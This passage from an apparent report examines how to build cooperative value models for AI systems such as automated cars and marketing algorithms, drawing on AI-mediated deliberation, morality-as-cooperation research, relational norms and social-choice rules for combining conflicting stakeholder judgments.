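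Mediators can easily favour the majority. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and a text analysis found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The researchers later repeated the procedure over three weekly sessions with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

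The procedure falls short as a form of justification because the system looks for the statement that people will endorse most, and people may endorse a statement because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. For example, a cyclist and a passenger could both accept that "cars should treat cyclists with care" without justifying any particular passing distance. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group that is badly informed about how automated cars brake could agree on a statement that reflects its mistakes.

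Later work has taken up these problems. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a system that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements when the group is large. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to trace. But a view held by one person at each table might disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it.

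They also propose showing participants how the system predicted they would vote, so that they can correct the prediction, and using AI to give people reliable information before they write their opinions. Both would help justify the judgments, although an assistant that informs people one by one could also steer them.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Volpe (2025). Habermas did not want people to organise discussion around reaching consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with the theory behind its name. Tessler et al. (2024) had anticipated part of this, noting that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a remaining disagreement. For value setting, such a statement would often be more useful than a vague agreement, if it includes each side's reasons.

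All this still takes participants' time, because they have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) attempts to remove this limit by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That could allow far more people to take part, but a cyclist whose representative argues for her never has to answer the passenger's objection herself. If the representatives reached an agreement, someone would still have to explain the reasons to her and find out whether she accepts them.

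## Writing the cooperative model

A cooperative model has to combine justified judgments, which tend to arrive one at a time, into a single account. For example, stakeholders' judgments might be that a car should leave a moving cyclist 1.5 metres of space, that employers should be straightforward with truck drivers about automation, and that a blind pedestrian should be able to tell what a car is about to do. A designer could accept all three and still not know what kind of vehicle to build, who should own it or who should be accountable for it.

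Besides the two visions of automated driving, Cecchini and colleagues sketch two models for marketing algorithms. In the free-market view, consumers may trade personal data for some gain, with informed consent and a right to opt out as sufficient protection. In the consumer-protection view, the risks to privacy and autonomy call for stricter rules that require companies to get people's opt-in first. Each sketch is a sentence or two long, and the researchers don't specify a format for a finished model.

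### What a model has to state

The format below combines ideas from several works. None of them proposes the whole list, so it is a suggestion to try out, not an established standard.

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Parties | Who uses the system, feels its effects or answers for it? |
| Role | What job does the system do, and which human job does it most resemble? |
| Contributions and benefits | What does each party give up, and what does it get in return? |
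| Expectations | What may each party count on from the others? |
| Breaches | What conduct would give a party good reason to stop cooperating? |
| Support | Which judgments, and whose, stand behind each entry? |

The entry on contributions and benefits makes the model cooperative. A party that gives something up and gets nothing back has little reason to go along with an arrangement, even if it is legal and profitable. A pedestrian who never rides in a car has to accept some risk from automated traffic, so the entry must include what she gets in return, such as fewer drunk drivers.

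The entry on support lets other people check and repair the model. If a later study shows that a judgment depended on whether respondents read a story or watched a video, the author can find every entry that relied on that judgment. Some entries will have no judgment behind them at first. The author should mark these as assumptions, which are the obvious things to ask about in the next survey.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

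*Is It Good to Cooperate* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) sets out and tests the theory of morality as cooperation, which is one source of content for the cooperative model. The theory starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In a non-zero-sum game, both players can gain, instead of one gaining at the other's expense. According to the theory, morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring non-zero-sum problems of human social life.

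When two cars reach a narrow bridge from opposite sides, they crash if both drive on, and neither gets across if both wait. Curry and his co-authors distinguish three ways of settling a conflict over a resource, and all three would work here. One driver can edge forward until the other backs down, which is a contest. The two sides can take turns, which is a form of division. Whoever reached the bridge first can cross first, which respects prior possession.

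Any of these is better than a crash, but they favour different people. A contest favours the bolder driver, and taking turns favours the side with the shorter queue. A designer who knows only that a rule should be cooperative therefore can't tell which rule to choose. This is one reason several cooperative models of the same technology can exist.

The theory identifies seven kinds of cooperation, each with its own moral value. The table's questions about cars are illustrations, since the three researchers were not writing about automated driving.

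| Kind of cooperation | Moral value | A question it raises about automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Family values | May a parent's car put her own child ahead of other people? |
| Coordinating with a group | Group loyalty | Should a car follow local driving customs that differ from the written rules? |
| Exchanging favours | Reciprocity | Should it keep giving way to drivers who never give way in return? |
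| Displaying strength or skill | Bravery | How assertively may it merge into heavy traffic? |
| Deferring to others | Respect | For whom must it always make room? |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | How should cars, buses and bicycles share the road? |
| Recognising prior possession | Property rights | Does the first car to reach a narrow bridge cross first? |

To test the theory, the researchers examined ethnographic records, or anthropologists' descriptions of how people live, from 60 societies. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* reports that there were more than 600 sources. The researchers looked for passages about the seven kinds of behaviour and noted whether people in each society considered the behaviour good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive.

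The exception was Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly. In *Universals of Morality (without God)*, Godfrey (2024) quotes Whitehouse's later explanation that such theft was a courageous assertion of dominance, so bravery took priority over respect for property.

Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. If a value is missing from the records of a society, its people may have rejected it or just never mentioned it to an anthropologist.

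This is strong evidence that people in very different societies approve of these seven kinds of behaviour. It doesn't show that all of morality is about cooperation, because the researchers searched only for those seven. The theory is also hard to refute. Curry and colleagues allow that people will condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This is sensible, but it lets a defender of the theory easily answer many counterexamples. An author could defend almost any traffic rule as cooperative in the same way.

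The seven kinds therefore work better as a checklist than as a source of answers. An author who has written only about safety and fairness can go down the list and notice, for example, that the model omits local driving customs.

### Which human roles an AI system can fill

Research on human relationships is another source of content. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, changes the topic and recommends that he look for help elsewhere. This response would be a serious failure from a mental health app but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor.

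Earp and his co-authors explain the difference with four functions that relationships can serve:

- Care is giving people what they need without expecting anything specific back.
- Transaction is an exchange in which each side expects a fair return.
- Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority, ideally to the benefit of both.
- Mating covers sexual and romantic bonds.

Each type of relationship calls for some functions and often rules out others. A boss may give orders and must pay for the work, but shouldn't flirt. In earlier research on a US sample, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements of behaviour in different relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. The strength of the expectations varies between cultures. Neighbours in a farming village may look after one another without keeping count, while neighbours in a city apartment block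 may owe each other very little. Earp and his co-authors stress that their model describes what people expect and can't show that the expectations are right.

An AI system can take over parts of these functions. It can respond to a person's needs at any hour without getting tired, but only because a company has programmed it to, and the help may stop when the subscription ends. If, as Earp and his co-authors assume, current systems have no feelings or welfare, the system can't benefit from anything the user gives in return. The user's actual exchange is with the company, which receives money and often data.

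Hierarchy is more complicated. An AI teacher might give such good instructions that pupils feel obliged to follow them. But if authority requires being able to take responsibility for decisions, the system has no authority, however competent it is. The same problem arises when the system is the subordinate. Soldiers must refuse an order to harm innocent civilians, and they are held accountable for what they decide. Designers can program a machine to refuse certain orders, but nobody can hold the machine accountable if it obeys the wrong one.

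The company is thus a party to the relationship even if the user never thinks about it. Earp and colleagues compare this to parents who hire a nanny, who cares for the child within the limits of her contract. But the parents care about the child for its own sake and would prepare it for the nanny's departure, while a company has no such reason to protect its users. When an update to Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped it from returning sexual advances, some users reported that the change had harmed them. A cooperative model should therefore list the company among the parties and state what it owes users before it changes the system's role.

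The four functions describe relationships between two partners. This mostly suits companion chatbots, but most people who encounter an automated car are strangers who never chose to deal with it. A cyclist has no transaction with the car and hardly expects it to look after her. Who goes first and how they divide the road matter more, and the seven kinds of cooperation cover these questions better. An author can use the relationship functions for owners and passengers, and the seven kinds for everybody else.

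In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim to satisfy the preferences of the user, the developer or humanity as a whole. They argue that all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate those standards.

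A passenger who is running late may want the car to tailgate. A designer who starts from preferences has to weigh that wish against the wishes of the people ahead. The designer can instead start from the car's role and ask what anyone who drives customers may do for them, which doesn't include tailgating. Starting from roles also lets different systems have different standards, so a society doesn't have to agree on a single set of values for all AI.

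Existing roles can be a poor guide, though. Earp and his co-authors point out that doctors used to be much more paternalistic, so an AI medical adviser modelled on an earlier generation of doctors would deny patients choices they now expect. A general-purpose assistant has few inherited standards to adopt, because no human profession does quite the same job.

Negotiation could help with both problems, but someone has to organise it. Earp and his co-authors suggest that regulators might require producers to declare publicly which role a system should fill. The public could then debate the declaration, and periodic surveys could show whether users see the system in the same role. Over time, the declared norms might become industry standards. Earp and his co-authors acknowledge that producers could manipulate the process or disclose only some of their intentions.

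### Two models of automated driving

The central idea of each model in the table comes from Cecchini and his co-authors, but the details are illustrative. The entry on support appears in the text below.

| Entry | Public transport | Private ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Riders, people on foot and on bicycles, taxpayers, the transport authority, the operator, bus and taxi drivers | Owners and their passengers, people on foot and on bicycles, manufacturers, regulators |
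| Role, by its closest human equivalent | A bus driver who answers to a public authority | A chauffeur who works for the owner within the law |
| Contributions and benefits | Riders share vehicles and sometimes wait, but can travel whatever their income. Taxpayers fund the service and get less traffic and pollution. Drivers lose their jobs and get early notice and retraining. | Owners pay for the car and can travel when and where they like. Manufacturers earn money and accept liability for the car's driving. People outside the car put up with traffic and get safer driving. |
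| Expectations | Poor districts get as good a service as rich ones. Cyclists get 1.5 metres. The authority gets full accident records. | Owners choose the destination. Cyclists get 1.5 metres. Manufacturers announce changes in how the car drives. |
| Breaches | The operator drops unprofitable routes or serves people who pay extra first | A manufacturer sells a setting that protects owners by endangering others |

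Several entries in the public transport model have some support. People interviewed in Brisbane complained about public transport, which supports including better service for riders, and American truck drivers wanted straightforward employers, which supports including early notice. But the truck drivers were also apprehensive about retraining, which suggests they might not accept it as fair compensation, so that part of the bargain needs more work.

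The evidence for the private model is easier to misread. Respondents in the study by Bonnefon et al. were more willing to buy a car that protects its passengers, but that is a preference, so it can't support an entry in a cooperative model. They also morally approved of sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians, and this judgment supports the entry on breaches. Professional drivers' love of driving isn't relevant, because the owner of a fully automated car doesn't drive it. The Korean finding that people prefer to place liability on manufacturers or software developers is more relevant, but those respondents were choosing as customers, so someone should also ask them who morally ought to be liable.

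Cecchini and his co-authors cite *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* (Dubljevic, List and colleagues, 2021) for the contrast between the two visions. In that study, 19 experts from fields such as engineering, philosophy and public policy rated 13 possible harms and eight possible benefits at a workshop in February 2020. They compared four scenarios: no automated vehicles, unregulated automated vehicles, regulated vehicles that individuals may own, and regulated vehicles that only commercial fleets may own.

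The experts considered regulated fleets the least harmful and most beneficial option, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership. They rated today's traffic the most harmful. Unregulated vehicles matched or beat the other options on only one benefit, promoting societal value, for example through economic activity.

The cited work supports the two models less strongly than the citation suggests. None of its scenarios involves public transport, and a commercial fleet may be closer to a taxi company than to a bus service. Its 21 harms and benefits include elderly people losing their licences and the marginalisation of communities, but not the two models' central values, which are the ability to travel regardless of income and the freedom to own a car.

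The experts were estimating consequences after long discussion rather than reporting moral intuitions. They saw the results of earlier rounds before rating again, so their agreement came partly from the procedure. Fifteen of the 19 experts co-wrote the paper.

Researchers therefore still have to collect the judgments at the centre of both models. They could ask whether a city does wrong if it lets automated transport serve only people who can afford it, and whether it does wrong if it bans private ownership of cars that are as safe as the fleet's. Anyone who answers yes to both would need another model, perhaps with public vehicles in the city centre and private ones elsewhere. The scenario that Dubljevic and colleagues found most beneficial also deserves its own model, since a commercial fleet fits neither column.

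### Whether moral judgment favours cooperation

Cecchini and his co-authors expect moral judgment to make people more inclined to accommodate others. If they are right, stakeholders' judgments should be fairly easy to combine into models that benefit everyone.

The study of 60 societies supports the weaker claim that people approve of cooperation, but not that they want to cooperate with everybody. Curry and his co-authors count favouring one's own group and taking revenge as forms of cooperation. They cite anthropological data in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribe revenge and 90 of 168 societies consider vengeance by a kin group legitimate. Such norms may hold a group together, but the people who suffer the revenge probably would not consider it cooperative.

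Residents of a quiet street may likewise sincerely judge that automated cars should keep away from their children, and persuade a manufacturer to route traffic through the next district. They are helping their families and being loyal to their neighbours, but the diverted traffic puts other people's children in more danger.

Research on moral conviction poses a more direct challenge. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis compared attitudes that people regarded as moral with equally strong attitudes that they did not. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed with them. In groups with mixed opinions, moral conviction was associated with less goodwill and cooperation, and with more trouble devising a procedure to resolve the disagreement. In *No Compromise* (2017), Timothy Ryan found that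 people who see a political issue in moral terms are more opposed to compromise and more inclined to punish politicians who compromise.

Cecchini and his co-authors cite as support for their view a study in which most participants used moral concepts such as fairness to justify their choice of an algorithm for allocating limited resources. But the participants chose different algorithms. People who all want a fair solution can still disagree about which one is fair, and nothing in the study suggests that using the same word made the participants more willing to compromise.

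The better evidence for their view comes from the car surveys, in which moral answers were less self-serving than purchasing decisions. This is compatible with Skitka's findings. Thinking morally may make a passenger more willing to lose a minute for a cyclist's safety, because only his convenience is at stake. It may also make two people less willing to compromise if one thinks private cars are unjust to the poor and the other thinks banning them violates freedom. If so, moral judgments will tend to produce models that are less selfish than people's preferences but harder to reconcile with one another.

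Moral content seems to reduce cooperation, and selecting the most confident moral judgments, as the method does, could make this worse. Skitka and her co-authors still found the effect of moral content after controlling for the strength of the attitudes, so it seems to hold even at the same level of confidence.

Researchers could test the claim directly by randomly assigning people to say either what an automated car ought to do at a crossing or what they would like it to do. Pairs who disagree would then have ten minutes to agree on a rule. If the pairs asked what the car ought to do agreed more often, and outsiders rated their rules as fairer to people who weren't in the room, Cecchini and his co-authors would have much better evidence for the claim.

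### Recognising a bad model

Some models fail because they fit every design. For example, a bus company and a luxury car manufacturer could both claim to comply with "Automated vehicles should provide safe, fair and sustainable mobility". An author can avoid this by naming a realistic design that the model rules out. The public transport model in the table rules out an operator that serves only profitable routes, and the private model rules out a safety setting that endangers pedestrians. If the author can't think of one, the model won't help an engineer.

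Other models omit a party, which is easy to miss because the remaining entries can look complete. The private ownership model in the table leaves out taxi drivers, who would lose customers if people's own cars could drive them home from the pub. An author can find missing parties by going through the list of harms that Dubljevic and his co-authors compiled and asking who would suffer each one. Loss of jobs points to the taxi drivers, and less walkable cities point to people on foot. It also helps to check whether any party on the list contributes without receiving anything. People who can't afford a car get safer streets under the private model, but they may still be stranded if buses lose so many passengers that the routes close.

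A model can also be based on a human role that the system can't fill. Calling an automated car a chauffeur suggests that it will refuse illegal orders, notice when a passenger falls ill and take responsibility for its mistakes. Engineers can program the refusal and perhaps install sensors that detect some medical emergencies. But a car can't take responsibility for anything, so the model has to specify a person or company that will.

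The comparison also leaves open when the car may overrule its owner. A human chauffeur might take the keys from an employer who has been drinking, but many owners would resent a machine that did so uninvited. Earp and his co-authors suggest letting competent users of AI systems authorise such interventions in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. A sober owner could instruct the car to refuse him manual control whenever he is drunk, and the model could list this refusal among the things he may expect from the car.

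## Deciding between well-founded models that conflict

Suppose a supermarket wants to use its customers' purchase records to choose which advertisements they see. Some people think it may do this as long as customers can opt out, while others think it must ask them first. Both groups may keep their views after careful checks for bias and a long exchange of arguments, but the supermarket still has to program its system one way or the other.

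Cecchini and colleagues call this kind of disagreement a reasonable intuition conflict. Two intuitions are in such a conflict if they meet three conditions:

- They favour opposing cooperative views of an AI application.
- Both are "provably unbiased", meaning that neither results from mere personal interest, social prejudice or a systematic mistake in interpreting information.
- Compelling normative reasons support both.

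One of their examples is marketing algorithms, where a free-market model with opt-out consent competes with a consumer-protection model with opt-in consent. Both models offer customers and companies a bargain, so both are cooperative. They conflict over customers who never change their settings. A supermarket may use these customers' records under opt-out consent but not under opt-in consent. Saying that each person should decide doesn't resolve the conflict, because both models already let each person decide.

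The condition about bias excludes some supporters on each side. An advertising executive may defend opt-out consent only because her bonus depends on it, and a customer may demand opt-in consent because he wrongly believes the supermarket records his conversations. The conflict is reasonable only if other people hold the same views without such interests or mistakes.

Defenders of the free-market model can appeal to adults' freedom to make voluntary agreements. Defenders of consumer protection can cite the risks to privacy and autonomy, and can point out that someone who has said nothing hasn't agreed to anything. "Compelling" here plausibly means that a fair-minded opponent would give the reasons some weight. It can't mean decisive, since decisive reasons couldn't support opposite conclusions.

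The example illustrates the concept but doesn't show that a real conflict meets all three conditions. Cecchini and his co-authors claim that intuitions about marketing are polarised, but they cite a textbook on computing ethics for this, not a study that checked people's judgments for bias.

### Can anyone prove that a judgment is unbiased?

Experiments can't show that a judgment is free of all bias, which "provably" seems to require. Each test checks for a particular bias, and nobody has a complete list of biases to test for, so a judgment that stays the same when the wording changes may still come from prejudice.

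Personal interest is especially hard to rule out, because people can benefit from a policy but support it for other reasons. Researchers could promise half the participants a share of the advertising revenue and see whether they support opt-out consent more than the other half do. If they don't, money probably doesn't explain the group's view, but it might still explain an individual member's.

A more realistic condition is that both judgments have passed the same published tests. A judgment can pass to a greater or lesser degree, and a later test can overturn the result.

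Cecchini and his co-authors don't say who would certify the result. The researchers who collected the judgments know the data best, but they also chose the standard of bias, which brings back the circularity objection. A panel that includes defenders of both models would be more credible, especially if its members agreed before the study which results would count against each model. A regulator could organise the panel, though the regulator may answer to a government that already prefers one of the models.

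The certifier would also have a good deal of power if only certified views could enter the political debate. Citizens don't have to prove they are unbiased before they vote, and it would be strange to demand this when the subject is AI. It seems better to publish the test results as information for the debate and let people dispute them.

### Three policies and two groups

The supermarket might consider three policies. Under the opt-out policy, it may use purchase records and share them with other companies unless the customer objects. Under the opt-in policy, it needs the customer's permission to do either. Under a mixed policy, it may use the records unless the customer objects, but needs permission to share them.

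Group A, 60% of the customers, leans towards the free-market model, and Group B, the other 40%, leans towards consumer protection. The ratings in the table are invented, and higher ratings are better.

| Policy | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.64** | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | **0.6** |
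| Opt-in | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

A majority vote selects the opt-out policy because 60% of customers rank it first. The vote does not measure how much anyone likes the alternatives. The opt-out policy would still win even if group A rated the mixed policy 0.99 and would lose almost nothing by accepting it.

The weighted sum multiplies each group's rating by its share of the customers and adds the results. For the opt-out policy, this gives

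(0.6 × 1.0) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.64.

Maximizing the sum also selects the opt-out policy, but for a different reason. Switching 100 customers to the mixed policy would take 0.4 points from each of the 60 members of group A, a total loss of 24, and give 0.5 points to each of the 40 members of group B, a total gain of only 20.

The weighted product raises each rating to the power of the group's share and multiplies the results:

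1.0⁰·⁶ × 0.1⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.40.

This rule depends on proportional changes in ratings, so a very low rating counts heavily against a policy. Switching to the mixed policy reduces group A's rating by 40% but makes group B's six times as high, so the mixed policy ranks first. It also ranks first under a rule that selects the policy with the highest minimum rating.

### What the ratings have to mean

Each rule assumes something about how one person's ratings compare with another's. Suppose the members of group B express themselves more strongly and double all their ratings, to 0.2, 1.2 and 2.0. The weighted sums become 0.68, 0.84 and 0.86, so the opt-in policy wins. The products all grow by the same factor, so the mixed policy still has the highest product. *FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on recommending food to households, proves that multiplying one person's ratings by a positive constant never changes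 which option has the highest product. It can change which option has the highest sum, as it does here.

The product rule has a different weakness, which is that its winner can change when one group adds the same amount to all its ratings. If group B instead adds 0.5 to all its ratings, every sum rises by 0.2 and the opt-out policy still has the highest sum. But the products become about 0.82, 0.76 and 0.30, so the opt-out policy now wins under the product rule too.

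Using the sum therefore requires one point to mean the same amount to everybody, while using the product requires zero to be in the right place for everybody. In the bargaining theory behind the product, zero is what each side would have if they failed to agree. For the supermarket's customers, this could be the existing law or the end of the loyalty scheme, and which of these is used as zero could decide the winner.

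Choosing the option with the highest minimum rating requires comparing levels between people, such as judging that a member of group B who gives a 0.1 is worse off than a member of group A who gives a 0.6. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) defines a compromise in roughly this way, as the option that maximises the lower of two people's ratings on a common scale, and claims that any theory of compromise requires comparisons between people. Choosing the option with the highest product of ratings partly avoids this requirement, because the result doesn't change if one person uses proportionally larger numbers, but this works only if everyone's zero is right.

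An obvious remedy is to put everyone on the same scale, for example by dividing each person's ratings by the difference between their highest and lowest. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two people rate how bad each option is for them: option X gets 2 and 4, option Y gets 4 and 2, and option Z gets 3 and 3. After the adjustment, X and Y tie. If the ratings of Z then change to 1 and 8, X wins, although nothing about X or Y has changed. Someone could exploit this at the supermarket by proposing an extreme policy that nobody would adopt, just to widen the range of the other side's ratings.

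A designer can also maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops methods for doing this. If the supermarket required every group's rating to be at least 0.3, only the mixed policy would qualify. A minimum rating is easier to explain to customers than an exponent, but the outcome depends on where it is set, since a minimum of 0.05 would allow the opt-out policy again.

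### Which compromise people choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether ordinary people's judgments fit the sum or the product better. Participants in the United States imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. In one scenario, one proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

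When the two rules disagreed, participants mostly chose the option with the larger product. Among those who saw only the numbers, 54% of answers favoured the product and 17% the sum. Other participants also saw charts, and between 67% and 76% of their answers favoured the product. One chart showed each proposal as a box whose volume equalled the product, which might have suggested the answer. But the preference for the product was also stronger among people who saw only a chart designed to show the sum.

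The answers given without charts are limited evidence. In scenarios where both rules selected the same proposal, only 42% of these answers matched it, when guessing would produce 33%. Many participants probably found the bare numbers hard to compare. With charts, agreement rose to between 64% and 76%.

The product also did better than choosing the highest minimum, and better than a sum with a penalty for inequality.

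Moore and her colleagues asked which proposal was the "best compromise", not which was fairest or which the health department should adopt. Someone could consider $51 for everyone the best compromise and still think the department should save people as much money as possible. The word "compromise" may also have steered people towards the middle.

The benefits were also quantities such as days and dollars, whereas the supermarket's customers rate policies according to their own moral views. A person who thinks it is wrong to use data without permission isn't simply asking for a larger share of something. The result is therefore decent evidence about how people like to divide benefits, but weaker evidence about how to settle a moral conflict.

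The choice of rule often won't matter. The sum and the product selected different options in 17% of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated at random, but in only 0.7% of the cases they drew from the Moral Machine. A design team can apply several rules and debate which to follow only if the results differ.

There is also a theoretical objection to the product. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that no arbitrator who follows the standard axioms of rational choice under risk can always agree with it. Suppose two groups of equal size rate one policy 1.0 and 0.1 and another policy 0.1 and 1.0. The products are equal, so an arbitrator who goes by the product is indifferent between the policies. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each group an expected rating of 0.55, which yields a higher product, so the arbitrator prefers the coin toss. According to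 the axioms, a coin toss between two equally good options can't be better than both. Many people would reply that the coin toss is fairer because it gives each group a chance. If they are right, the axioms leave out something that matters.

### Choosing a rule is a moral choice

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that researchers can't avoid moral theory by collecting and combining everybody's views, as some hope to. Someone still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure people's views and which procedure to use, and these are moral decisions.

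They illustrate this with the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. A moderation system has to decide whether to remove it from a social media post. The protection of children favours removal, while public access and historical importance favour leaving it up. If the system counts favourable considerations, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. But each option also has one consideration against it, so if any unfavourable consideration acts as a veto, the same moral information makes neither option permissible.

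The problem persists when arguments replace votes. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms, and the software works out which arguments are compatible. Two sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one for leaving the matter to the parents. To choose between them, the software needs a ranking of values such as legality, responsibility and privacy, which the paper takes as given. It also needs a way to compare sets of values. One method in the paper favours calling the police, while another accepts both sets.

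If Baum and Slavkovik are right, the experiments on compromise can't settle which rule to use either. Adopting the product because most participants preferred its results would mean choosing a rule by majority rule, and someone who rejects majority rule has no reason to accept a choice made that way.

A team can still reject some rules without a complete moral theory. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome in which two people suffer losses of 1 and 2 with one in which each loses 3. Several common measures of inequality favour the second outcome because it is perfectly equal, but hardly anyone would defend that choice, since it leaves both people worse off.

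### Twenty-one criteria and their weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis breaks a large choice into smaller ones. People score each option on each criterion, give every criterion a weight, and add up the weighted scores. Dubljevic and colleagues used this method to compare four scenarios for automated driving. Regulated commercial fleets scored slightly higher than regulated private ownership.

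Their 19 experts could rate the importance of the criteria on any scale. The researchers rescaled each expert's points to a total of 100, and most experts had similar priorities. The researchers admit that weighting harms and benefits together in this way is "problematic", but suggest that it may reveal how much each expert cares about one compared with the other. The split between harms and benefits may also reflect the length of the lists. An expert who considers all the criteria equally important will give harms 62% of the weight, because there are 13 harms and eight benefits.

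This doesn't change the fleets' first-place ranking, however. They had both the lowest total harm and the highest total benefit, so they stay ahead however much harms count relative to benefits. They also had the lowest harm when the researchers added up the scores without weights. The order could still change if criteria on which private ownership does better were given more weight, and the paper doesn't report a test of this.

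The larger problem is that the freedom to own a car isn't on the list, which gives it a weight of zero. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fleets lead by an average of 0.5 points on the existing criteria and private ownership leads by 4 points on freedom. If freedom receives a share *w* of the total weight, private ownership wins when

4*w* > 0.5 × (1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is greater than one ninth, or about 11%. The calculation can't tell anybody how much freedom should count. But it gives the two sides a much narrower question to argue about than whether private cars are good for society.

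### Different rules for different people

Different places don't always need the same policy. Cecchini and colleagues think it plausible that trade-offs should depend on local culture and politics. They suggest that the United States may be more receptive to the free-market model of marketing and to private automated cars, while the European Union may lean towards consumer protection and public transport. They infer this from political history and offer no survey of current opinion in either place.

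Regional defaults help only to the extent that people who disagree live apart. If all of group A lived in one region and all of group B in another, each region could have its group's favourite policy and everyone would give a rating of 1.0. But real regions are mixed. If 60% of Americans and 40% of Europeans belonged to group A and the rest to group B, giving each region its majority's favourite policy would leave 40% of the people in each region giving a rating of 0.1. The average rating in each region would be 0.64, the same as under a majority vote in the original example.

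Letting individuals choose avoids this. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which leaves certain decisions to the individual, whatever other people prefer. Someone who considers nudity wrong may want a phone that blocks nude images, and other people's views are no reason to refuse them one. Sen also showed that no procedure can always respect this individual authority and meet certain other desirable conditions.

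Individual choice works best when it mainly affects the person choosing. A customer can decide how her own shopping records are used, but her contact list also contains information about her friends. A passenger in an automated car shouldn't be able to choose how much room the car leaves a cyclist, because the cyclist bears the risk. Even for shopping records, someone has to set the default for customers who never choose.

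### Leaving the choice to politics

The main advantage of leaving these trade-offs to politics, as Cecchini and his co-authors do, is legitimacy. Group B has more reason to accept an opt-out law if its representatives helped make the decision and can try to reverse it after the next election. It has much less reason to accept the same policy from a supermarket that preferred the weighted sum. A law also binds all supermarkets, so none loses business by respecting privacy. And political negotiation can produce new options, such as the mixed policy, whereas a formula can only rank the options it is given.

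Politicians still need a rule for choosing between conflicting models. Legislatures usually vote by majority, and constitutional rights guarantee minorities a minimum that no majority may take away. Awkwardly, the proposal carefully removes personal interest from people's intuitions, then hands the results to a process in which supermarkets and advertisers can lobby for their own interests. Cecchini and his co-authors hope that politicians will find legitimate trade-offs more easily once they know which conflicts come from bias. That is plausible, but nothing obliges politicians to use the information.

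A design team still has no decision, no deadline and no default to use in the meantime. It also doesn't know which questions are important enough to send to politicians. Parliaments won't debate every setting in a loyalty scheme, so the team will settle most of them itself.

A team may choose a rule without noticing. Developers of chat assistants often ask people which of two responses is better and train a model to predict the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, this method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. The Borda count scores an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Many developers first replace people's answers about each pair of responses with the majority's answer, and they are then using a different rule, which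 counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins.

Applied to the supermarket, the Borda count gives the opt-out policy 60%, the mixed policy 50% and the opt-in policy 40%. Now suppose someone adds a near-copy of the mixed policy that everyone ranks just below the original. The original beats its copy every time, so its score rises to 67% and it wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the first three policies. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies are common among responses written by language models, so which responses happen to be sampled could affect what the assistant learns.

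*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* turns public preferences into an initial rule for automated driving. As a next step, the researchers plan a continuing exchange between designers and public institutions, in which legal oversight, public input and experience on the road would lead to revisions of the rule. This would give a team something to build while the debate continues, but it is unclear whether the institutions would respond quickly enough.

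Until politicians decide, the supermarket could start with opt-in consent, because that policy is the easiest to reverse. The supermarket can begin sharing records later if the law allows, but it can't reliably recall records that other companies already hold. Group A could fairly complain that a temporary rule gives the other side what it wants for as long as the debate lasts, so the supermarket should also announce a date to review the policy.

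## Turning a cooperative model into design requirements

In the public transport model of automated driving, people should be able to travel independently whatever their income. An engineer can't program that goal or check whether a finished vehicle achieves it until someone decides what it means for fares, waiting times and booking.

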